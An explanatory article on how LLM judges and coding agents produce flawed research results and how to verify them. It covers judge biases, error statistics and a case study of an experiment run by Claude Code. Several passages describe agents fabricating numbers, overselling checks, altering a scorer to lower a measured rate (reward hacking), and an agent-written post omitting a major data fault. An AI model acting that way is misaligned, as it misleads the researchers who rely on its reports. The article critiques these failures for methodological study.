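# LLM judges and coding agents in AI research: how their results go wrong and how to verify them

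## Language models as graders and as experimenters

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces new text in response to text it receives. Researchers who study these models have to label a lot of writing, for example by marking whether an answer is correct or misleads the user. They also need code that puts questions to a model, stores the answers and counts the results. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of this work, but language models now do much of it, in two roles. An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to grade or label text, such as another model's answers. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that writes files, runs commands and reads their output over many steps with little supervision.

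The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to know which chatbots people prefer, but found human ratings "exceptionally slow and costly". So they collected six chatbots' answers to 80 questions and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on the opening question of each conversation, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

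Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the LLM judge against human judgments. The team used language models to read the papers for this survey. Researchers also annotated 110 of the papers by hand, and their annotations agreed with the models' 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge.

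Price explains much of this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judges, ranging from \$0.15 to \$5 per million tokens of input. A token is a word or part of one, and a million tokens is enough for about a thousand answers of several hundred words each. The main gain from agents is time. An agent writes thousands of lines of working code in minutes, according to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026), but a person may then need days or weeks to check them.

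Many researchers check far less than that. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts that researchers wrote in 2025, each about one task they had done with an AI tool. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3%, and review by another person in 2%. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers to leave all the coding in a 30-hour project to AI, and to check it by questioning the same model until they feel confident. This check is weak because a model that has misunderstood the experiment can repeat the misunderstanding when it explains its code.

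### One small experiment, from question to write-up

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new prompt makes a chatbot deceive its users less often. The prompt is an instruction that the chatbot receives before every question, and the new version tells it to admit when it has not done something. The team needs 500 questions designed to elicit deception, such as requests to confirm that the chatbot has tested code it never ran. The chatbot answers each question once under the old prompt and once under the new one, for a total of 1,000 answers.

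A coding agent can write the 500 questions in a few minutes. A person writing them by hand would notice, perhaps by the fiftieth, that the questions had begun to repeat or that some gave the chatbot no opportunity to lie.

The agent then writes the script that sends the questions and saves the answers. Suppose the script misspells the new prompt's file name, fails to find the file, and uses the old prompt for both halves of the experiment. It finishes without an error, and the team wrongly concludes that the new prompt has no effect. A person writing the script would probably have printed a few complete requests before the long run and seen that the new prompt was missing. An agent may do this too, but to find out, somebody has to read the transcript (the full record of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs) or check the artifacts (the code, data, logs and result files from the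 run).

Some requests time out while the script is collecting answers, and it saves a blank for each one. Anyone scrolling through the file would see the blanks. If they aren't removed, each one is counted as an answer without deception, which lowers the measured deception rate.

The judge then receives the question, the answer and a description of what counts as deceptive, and returns a label. If an answer is false only because the chatbot lacked the relevant knowledge, a human grader would ask whether that counts as deception, but a judge with two labels will usually just choose one. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, gives its judge a third label, for hallucination (confident invention) or lack of ability, when it tests for deception that the user has not asked for. It also compared three candidate judges' labels with human labels before choosing Kimi-K2.6.

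A scorer, the program or model that turns an experiment's output into the reported number, now computes the deception rate, which is the number of deceptive answers divided by the total number of answers. If 50 of 500 answers are deceptive under the old prompt and 30 of 500 under the new one, the rate falls from 10% to 6%. But if the scorer drops every answer whose label it cannot read, it may divide by 463 under one prompt and 498 under the other. A person doing the division would question that difference. An agent told to lower the rate could also alter the scorer. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure.

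Finally, the agent drafts the report. Its draft may leave out the timeouts and odd questions that a person who had done the work would remember. It may also contain fabrication, which is a reported number, figure or check that no run produced, or overselling, which makes the work seem more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. In the eleven experiments of *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), Claude Code did the implementation, and the human researcher was consistently the one who raised doubts.

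### An experiment run almost wholly by Claude Code

*Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*, a post by Florian Dietz on the forum LessWrong, reports a study in which a language model was both experimenter and grader. Dietz proposed that a model that can never tell whether it is being tested will be more open about its own bad impulses. Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, narrowed this idea to something testable, designed the protocol, wrote the code, generated the inputs, ran the experiment, graded the answers and wrote nearly all of the post. The work took about a day, including about two hours of Dietz's time.

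In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each did 50 advisory tasks, such as giving investment advice or making a hiring decision, under four conditions, for a total of 400 runs. Half of the runs included a planted note, supposedly from an earlier session, that recommended something improper, such as steering users towards the company's own products. Half of the runs with the note, and half of those without it, also included a paragraph warning the model that someone might have altered its inputs to test it. Before doing the task, the model had to name three possible biases in itself, and the graders scored from 0 to 3 how clearly it had identified the planted note. A score of 2 or above counted as detection. The warning raised the detection rate from 90% to 100% for Claude (45 to 50 of 50 answers) and from 52% to 82% for GPT-4o (26 to 41 of 50).

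The graders were eight sub-agents, separate Claude Code sessions that each read the experiment's design and then graded 50 answers. Dietz thought they did noticeably better work than a judge with a short prompt, and one of them found a bug in how the code read the data. But only one of the eight flagged a data fault that affected 68% of the runs. Dietz also had to step in when Claude wrote ordinary evaluation code after the two had agreed to use sub-agents.

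The post's list of limitations includes the graders knowing the hypothesis and Claude grading Claude, but it omits the 68% fault. Its conclusion calls the effect "much larger for Claude", which is true only for the strictest score, where Claude went from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o from 4% to 14%. On the headline measure, GPT-4o gained three times as many percentage points as Claude. The sentence offering the code and data ends in an empty placeholder instead of a link. Human authors make mistakes like these too, and one project cannot show how often agents make them. But a person grading 400 answers by hand would have had about 270 chances to notice the 68% fault.

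### Four measures on one table of 100 answers

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct and usually get from trained people. A calibration set is a set of items with both kinds of label that researchers use to estimate the judge's errors. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| | People: deceptive | People: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
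| Judge: deceptive | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Judge: honest | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A positive item here is a deceptive one. Sensitivity, the share of truly positive items that the judge marks positive, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity, the share of truly negative items that the judge marks negative, is 82 out of 90, or 91%. Precision, the share of items marked positive that are truly positive, is only 8 out of 16, or 50%.

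The judge and people agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but this doesn't show whether the judge can detect deception at all, because only 10 of the answers are deceptive. A second judge that labels every answer "honest" without reading it would also agree with people on 90 answers, yet its sensitivity would be zero because it would miss all 10 deceptive ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

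kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first judge labels 16% of the answers deceptive, and people label 10% deceptive. If both labeled answers at random in those proportions, they would agree on "deceptive" for 1.6% of the answers (0.16 × 0.10) and on "honest" for 75.6% (0.84 × 0.90). Chance agreement is therefore 77.2%, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the second judge, chance agreement equals the observed agreement of 90%, so kappa is 0.

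According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers who replace human raters with a judge typically justify it only by reporting a measure of agreement between the two. Norman and colleagues point out that this is often still raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. They calculate that a judge with "85% agreement" on the questions from the 2023 study has a kappa, which does correct for chance, of only about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Zheng's team measured 66% agreement when ties were included, which would give a kappa of 0.49 if all three outcomes were equally common.

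Precision also needs care because it depends on how common the positive items are. The deception judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) had a sensitivity of 88.9%, a specificity of 88.6% and a precision of 94.4% against human labels. These figures imply that about two thirds of the answers were deceptive. If only one in ten had been deceptive, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 46%. Sensitivity and specificity can also change under distribution shift, when researchers use a judge on items that differ from those they tested it on.

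The names of these measures also vary between papers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 9.3% for its judge, GPT-5.1, meaning that people rejected 9.3% of the judge's "lie" labels. This is one minus precision, but elsewhere the term usually means one minus specificity. For the first judge in the table, one minus precision is 50% and one minus specificity is 9%.

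### Does it repeat, is it valid, and did it happen as described?

A result can be sound in one of these respects and fail in another. Repeatability is the easiest to test, since a researcher only has to run the judge again, but a judge that always chose the first answer would pass that test. Norman and colleagues ran their judges repeatedly and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on every repetition but still clearly leaned towards one position. Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge without position bias would do so half the time.

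Validity, whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, is harder to establish because the judge's scores must be compared with an independent standard. For deception, there may be no such standard. *Confidently Deceptive* reports kappas of 0.39 to 0.63 between its judge and three other models, but warns that agreement between judges is not accuracy, since these answers have no true labels. Human majority labels are the best substitute, though people also disagree about deception.

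Checking whether the result was produced as described means examining the files and their history. In Barnes's example, step 8 of a project uses data from step 2. An agent later changes the step 2 script without telling anyone, which leaves the step 8 result out of date. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for this kind of assurance, from version-controlled results that a person has verified to a public archive from which independent researchers have regenerated the analysis. He says the scale does not cover accuracy, so a fully documented experiment can still have used a bad judge.

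The study in *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* needs three different checks. Running the same Claude graders again would show whether the detection rates are stable. Human graders who did not know which answers came with the warning could show whether the scores favoured the hypothesis. Neither check would show how the fault in 68% of the runs affected the result, so someone would also have to examine the data files.

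## How an LLM judge mislabels individual answers

A judge may label a single answer, as in the deception experiment, or read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Much of the evidence on judge errors comes from these comparisons, because researchers can swap the order of the answers or pad one and see whether the verdict changes.

Norman and colleagues describe their study as the largest test of this kind. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three standard benchmarks. MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng's team in 2023, has 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The team compared every judge's verdicts with these labels,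 and had 17 of the judges repeat the MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times with the answers in both orders. They switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models write before answering, so the results may not hold for judges that use it.

### The order of the two answers

When a judge receives two answers in one prompt, their order can decide the verdict. Suppose two answers explain equally well how to reset a password. A judge that favors the first position picks answer A, but picks answer B when the researcher swaps them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the effect is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

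In the test by Norman's team, reversing the order changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Here are eight of the 17 judges, oldest first.

| Judge | Released | Verdicts changed by order, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by order, JudgeBench | Kappa with correct labels, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.28 |
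| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.61 |

The best new judges show almost none of this bias, but some recent models still do. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table, changed about one verdict in nine when the order of the answers was reversed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a similar spread on 419 deliberately tricky pairs. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% from four recent MiniMax models. Among the eight judges in the paper, the more accurate ones nearly always changed fewer verdicts.

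The direction of position bias also varies from task to task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, it more often favoured the second. Among the 329 pairs that *BayesJudge* (2026) counts as biased, it chose the second summary in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight position preference on MT-Bench, but on SummEval it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first once. A researcher therefore can't look up a judge's position bias and subtract it. The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does. This doubles the number of judgments, but it is essential with a weak judge. In that study, Llama 3 8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76% of the 1,120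 pairs.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge may treat length as a sign of quality even when the extra words add nothing. A correct one-line answer can then lose to the same line followed by two paragraphs of general advice. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from medicine, where some judges still gave long answers high scores after the experimenters had paired those answers with unrelated questions.

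Newer judges seem much less prone to length bias. In the test by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship. They caution that they used only one rubric (the grading instructions in the judge's prompt). Yang, Hou and Yang tested length more directly by adding the same harmless filler text to answers. Their measure of bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. So length may matter little in ordinary comparisons, but deliberate padding still changes some verdicts.

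An answer's layout can also affect the judge's label. In February 2026 RAND, an American research institute, released a free tool that tests for this and several other errors, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). A researcher supplies a set of answers and the judge's instructions, and a language model rewrites the answers in ways that should or should not change the label. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one before the judge labels it.

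| Test | What the tool changes | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites the answer so that the opposite label is correct | Changes its label |
| Format | Adds or removes blank lines, spaces or indentation | Keeps its label |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning | Keeps its label |
| Length | Expands or shortens the answer with the same facts | Keeps its label |
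| Repetition | Nothing; sends the same item several times | Gives the same label each time |
| Graded scale | Writes new answers that deserve each score on the scale | Gives the intended score |
| Agent transcript | Edits an agent's transcript so that it breaks or satisfies the rubric | Notices the edit |

The team used the tool to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On HarmBench, where the judge decides whether an answer is harmful, the judges gave the expected label for 50% to 62% of the answers with a changed layout and for 72% of the paraphrased ones. Layout changes also hurt the judges' performance more than paraphrasing did on student essays, but less on FORTRESS, a benchmark that covers misuse threatening national security or public safety.

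These figures are weak evidence about the effect of formatting. The team started from only ten answers per benchmark. They also compared each label with the expected one rather than with the judge's label for the original answer, so a judge that had already mislabeled the original counts as failing the formatting test. The paper presents the results as preliminary. The tool is more useful than the numbers because researchers can run it on their own judge and data.

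### Preference for its own answers

Ansari's team had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written which. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

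Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the self-preference is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so this bias persists in very recent judges. It appeared with and without a rubric, and was about half as large in simulated conversations between doctors and patients.

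Revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the effect, by 0.09 places, so brand names are an unlikely cause. Familiarity may explain it better. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured low-perplexity answers in general, which would lead a judge to favour its own style without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family, even with a rubric, and models that behave similarly to them. Grading a model with a different model from the same company therefore doesn't remove the problem.

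### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Unless the prompt includes a reference answer, a judge has to work out the correct one itself. For example, a judge that wrongly treats `range(1, 10)` in Python as including 10 will approve code that makes the same mistake and may reject code that doesn't.

A judge's inability to tell good answers from bad can look like self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the earlier evidence didn't separate the two. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again. A judge with no self-preference should vote for both poor answers equally often, so only the difference between the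 two rates counts as self-preference.

Repeating four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets, eliminated an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B had given its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance.

The result doesn't refute the finding by Ansari's team, because Roytburg's team used older and mostly smaller models. In the Roytburg data, the self-preference that remained after the control grew with model size. For the Qwen 2.5 family on one set of open-ended questions, it was about zero for the three smallest models and 5, 9 and 12 percentage points for the three largest. But Ansari's team had no independent record of which medical answers were correct, so some of their 1.22 places may come from models mistaking their own wrong answers for correct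 ones. Using a judge from another company avoids self-preference, but it doesn't help with questions that both models get wrong.

Newer models have improved more on this cause of wrong labels than on any other. On JudgeBench, where guessing would score about 50%, GPT-4o (May 2024) picked the correct answer 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (both February 2026) did so about 96% of the time. How well a judge matches human preferences does not predict this skill. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Even a strong judge will mislabel answers for this reason if researchers ask it to grade work at the limit of what current models can do.

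### Leniency towards wrong answers

An LLM judge may pass a wrong answer that is fluent, well organised and mostly true because it misses the one false step. For example, an agent's report on an experiment might describe the method correctly but include a test that the agent never ran. A judge that checks only whether the report is complete will pass it.

For the agent test in RAND's tool, the researchers edited 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, so that each broke the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick missed 2 each. In the reverse test, where the edited transcripts satisfied the rubric, Gemini wrongly failed 4 of 16 and the others failed 1 each. So Opus was the most lenient of the four and Gemini the strictest. Dev and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison with human exam graders,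 in which language models tended to mark too generously.

It is hard to say whether newer judges are less lenient. Opus 4.5 was the newest of the four and missed the most, but with 16 transcripts the gap between 5 and 2 could easily be chance.

### The wording of the rubric

Small differences in a rubric can change what the judge measures. In the deception experiment, one rubric might define a deceptive answer as one that "contains a false statement", and another as one that "contains a statement the chatbot had reason to know was false". Only the first rubric counts an honest mistake as deception. If the rubric doesn't match the researcher's question, the researcher will get wrong labels even if the judge applies it perfectly.

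The order and wording of a prompt can change a model's output even when the task stays the same. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that position bias occurs even when the judge grades a single answer, because a rubric that lists the possible scores turns grading into a choice from a list. Putting "5: excellent" before or after "1: poor" can shift the scores, and so can the order of the criteria. The study recommends shuffling the options and combining the results. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites an experiment on mathematical comparisons in which the words "more", "less" or "equal" in the question made models more likely to give the matching answer, even though the underlying problem was the same.

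The number of possible scores also affects how often a judge is wrong. In RAND's trial, the four judges gave the expected label 60% to 79% of the time on the two benchmarks with yes-or-no labels, but 37% to 53% of the time on essays scored from 1 to 6. Many of the essay errors were small. On the test that covered the whole scale, the judges were off by less than half a point on average. A study that ranks the essays could tolerate these errors, but one that counts how many essays scored at least 4 might not.

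Stronger judges gave more stable results when Yang, Hou and Yang varied the prompt, but even the strongest judge can't correct for a rubric that specifies the wrong criteria.

### Different verdicts on repeated runs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one partly at random. If a judge gives "deceptive" a 55% chance and "honest" 45%, the same answer will get different labels on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model picks the most probable token. Norman's team cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

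The judges in this comparison all ran at temperature 0. A single run matched the judge's majority verdict across repeated runs 97% of the time on MT-Bench and 95% of the time on JudgeBench. Reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict more often than rerunning the judge did.

Qwen 3 8B, the consistent but biased judge mentioned earlier, had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest, at 0.888, but its JudgeBench kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for Qwen. Choosing between the two on repeatability alone would have meant picking the much worse judge. Newer models are not clearly more repeatable. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.932 and the much older GPT-4o-mini scored 0.959.

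A majority vote over several runs reduces randomness but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. When Yang, Hou and Yang took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on their tricky pairs, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Whether a judge notices the changes that matter

Swapping, padding and repetition all test whether a judge ignores what it should ignore. A judge that gave every answer the same label would pass all three. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two things:

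S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A perfect judge scores 1 on both. A judge that never changes its verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that reacts to every edit has the reverse. The average of the two is 0.5 in both cases, so the researchers insist on reporting both numbers. (They call R "construct sensitivity", but it is not the sensitivity defined earlier.)

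The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In the claim "The drug may reduce pain in adults under 40", reordering the sentence is harmless, but changing "adults under 40" to "all adults" widens its scope, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Three annotators labelled 478 such edits without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the team kept an edit only if most of them agreed on its effect. This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. The team dropped the two kinds of harmless edit that added length, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

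Seven judges then graded the sentences. The team converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off for each judge, set so that the judge ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. The average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that people considered important. They caught 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that strengthened it. They caught only 21% of the edits that removed a cautious word such as "may".

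Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 0.56, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 0.09. The team tested no frontier model, so it is unclear whether the strongest current judges do better. R may also be somewhat too low, because a judge can detect a change too small to affect its grade. The abstract also claims that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body lists this as not measured.

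To find out why earlier tests had missed the problem, Chen's team examined the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors only on surface form (length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and the number of cautious words). The predictors picked the answer labeled as better in 67.4% of pairs on MT-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% on RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of the answers. From these results, the paper claims that surface form alone reproduces 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, but the range covers only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time.

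Guessing would give 50%, so the predictor's advantage is between 5 and 17 percentage points. On MT-Bench, the advantage is about half the 35-point gap between guessing and a good judge's 85% agreement. A judge could therefore reach a respectable score on these benchmarks partly by responding to how answers look, and readers could not tell this from the score. The finding does not prove that judges do this, because better answers may also tend to look different.

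### Where a simple rubric judge is good enough

On many tasks, an LLM judge given a plain prompt with a rubric works about as well as anything else. Dev and colleagues write on RAND's page for the tool that recent studies found such judges equal to or better than more complex methods in several fields, and far faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders. A judge doesn't have to be perfect to replace people, because people also disagree with each other. In a direct comparison by Yang, Hou and Yang, the best judge's kappa was 0.62 and the human kappa was 0.56 on 200 answers to technical questions, each with one of three grades. On PandaLM, a broad set of answer pairs, the best judge reached 0.75 and humans reached 0.92.

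Judges do well when there are few labels and the answers differ greatly. On RewardBench, 14 of the 21 judges in Norman's test had a kappa above 0.80. Judges also match people on open-ended chat, partly because people agree only moderately about which answer they prefer. The strongest recent models are reliable on mathematics and coding problems they can solve themselves.

LLM judges do worse when they must give an exact score on a long scale, find a fault in a long transcript, or choose a label that depends on a few words. Whether an answer is deceptive often depends on a few words. For example, a chatbot that ran no tests is lying if it says "the tests pass", but not if it says "the tests should pass".

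## How labelling errors become false findings

Researchers usually publish a rate, such as the share of answers that are deceptive, or a difference between two rates, rather than the judge's individual labels. If the judge mislabels many answers, the rate is usually wrong too, because false positives and false negatives cancel out fully only when they are equal in number. The size of the error depends on the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and how common the behaviour really is.

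### The true rate and the reported rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, connect these numbers with a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect screening tests:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Here θ (theta) is the true rate, q1 is sensitivity, q0 is specificity, and p is the rate the judge will report on average. The term θ·q1 is the share of all items that the judge correctly marks positive, and (1 − θ)(1 − q0) is the share it wrongly marks positive.

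Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are deceptive, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the judge catches 90 of them. The other 900 are honest, but the judge flags 180 of those as well. It therefore reports 270 deceptive answers, or 27%:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

The reported rate is almost three times the true one, and two thirds of the flagged answers are honest. Most of the error comes from false alarms, because honest answers far outnumber lies. Wrongly flagging 20% of the 900 honest answers adds 180 to the count of lies, while missing 10% of the 100 actual lies removes only 10.

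If 90% of the answers were deceptive, the same judge would report only 83%. Its false alarms and misses balance only when the true rate is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is two thirds for this judge. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. A judge that rarely raises false alarms has a much lower balance point. For a judge with a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the balance point is about 5%, so it would understate a true rate of 10%.

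Grading more answers narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the bias from the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 grading 1,000 answers, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions, but the usual interval, which ignores the judge's errors, almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

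The same problem affects scales with more than two labels. In another simulation, the team gave each of 1,000 imaginary conference papers one of six grades, then had them graded again by a judge that leaned towards the middle of the scale. The judge reported about 312 papers as a "weak accept", although only 250 deserved it. It reported about 40 of the 50 that deserved a "strong reject".

### When the errors are the same in both conditions

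Many studies only need to know whether one condition has a higher rate than another, and it is tempting to assume that a judge's errors will cancel out in the comparison. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in conditions A and B, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives:

p(A) − p(B) = (θ(A) − θ(B)) × (q1 + q0 − 1)

The constant part of the false alarms cancels out, but the difference shrinks because it is multiplied by q1 + q0 − 1. This factor is 0.7 for the judge above and zero for a judge that labels at random, because a random judge's sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1.

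In the experiment on the new prompt, the true rate of deception falls from 10% to 6%, but this judge would, on average, report a fall from 27% to 24.2%. A prompt that removed 40% of the deception would therefore seem to remove about 10%.

The smaller difference is also harder to tell from chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With correct labels, a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02. With the judge's labels it gives about 0.31, so the team would probably decide that the prompt doesn't work. They would need about five times as many answers to get back to 0.02.

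*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a general condition for avoiding bias when a researcher uses model labels to study how an outcome depends on other variables. The labelling errors must average zero for every combination of those variables, and they must be unrelated to the true outcome. An imperfect judge with two labels cannot satisfy this. Mislabelling a deceptive answer always lowers the count of deceptive answers and mislabelling an honest one always raises it, so the errors depend on the true outcome. About the best a researcher can expect from uncorrected labels is therefore that a real difference will look too small.

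### When the judge makes more errors in one condition

Now suppose the new prompt has no effect on deception but makes the chatbot's answers shorter. A short answer contains fewer sentences that the judge could mistake for a lie, so specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True deception rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
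| Reported deception rate | 27% | 13.5% |

The judge reports half as much deception, although the chatbot's honesty has not changed. With 500 answers per prompt, the p-value would be about one in ten million, so this false finding would pass even a very strict significance threshold. The error can also hide an increase in deception. If the new prompt had raised the true rate to 15%, the judge would have reported 17.8%, which still looks like an improvement on 27%.

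Testing the judge against human labels may not reveal the problem. In this example, the judge agrees with people on 81% of answers under the old prompt and 94.5% under the new one. A team that checked a mixed sample from both would find about 88% agreement and might reasonably be satisfied.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a real case from research on online conversations. In data labelled by language models, discussions appeared to escalate when people addressed each other as "you", a pattern the study attributes to the labelling. The bias appeared on every forum the study examined, but not in dialogues with chatbots. Checking the labels against human labels did not reveal the bias, and correcting for the judge's measured error rates did not remove it, because it depended on where in a conversation the errors fell.

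Uneven errors can also change which model appears to be best. Lee and colleagues had several judges, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, choose between answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They found that raw judge verdicts could rank the chatbots differently from the human votes. Two teams with the same answers and the same question could also reach different conclusions because they used different judges. *Benchmark Illusion* reports that even frontier models disagree persistently when they label the same data, and that each has its own pattern of errors.

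### How repeated sampling collects false positives

Some experiments ask whether a model ever does something. A researcher might send the same request 100 times and record a success if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge with excellent specificity can be badly wrong on this kind of question. If all n answers are harmless, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − q0ⁿ

With a specificity of 0.99 and 100 harmless answers, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

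| Harmless answers per request | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent. But answers to the same request resemble each other, so a judge may wrongly flag most of the answers to one request and none to another. The average chance of a false alarm per request is therefore lower than in the table, but it still rises with every extra sample.

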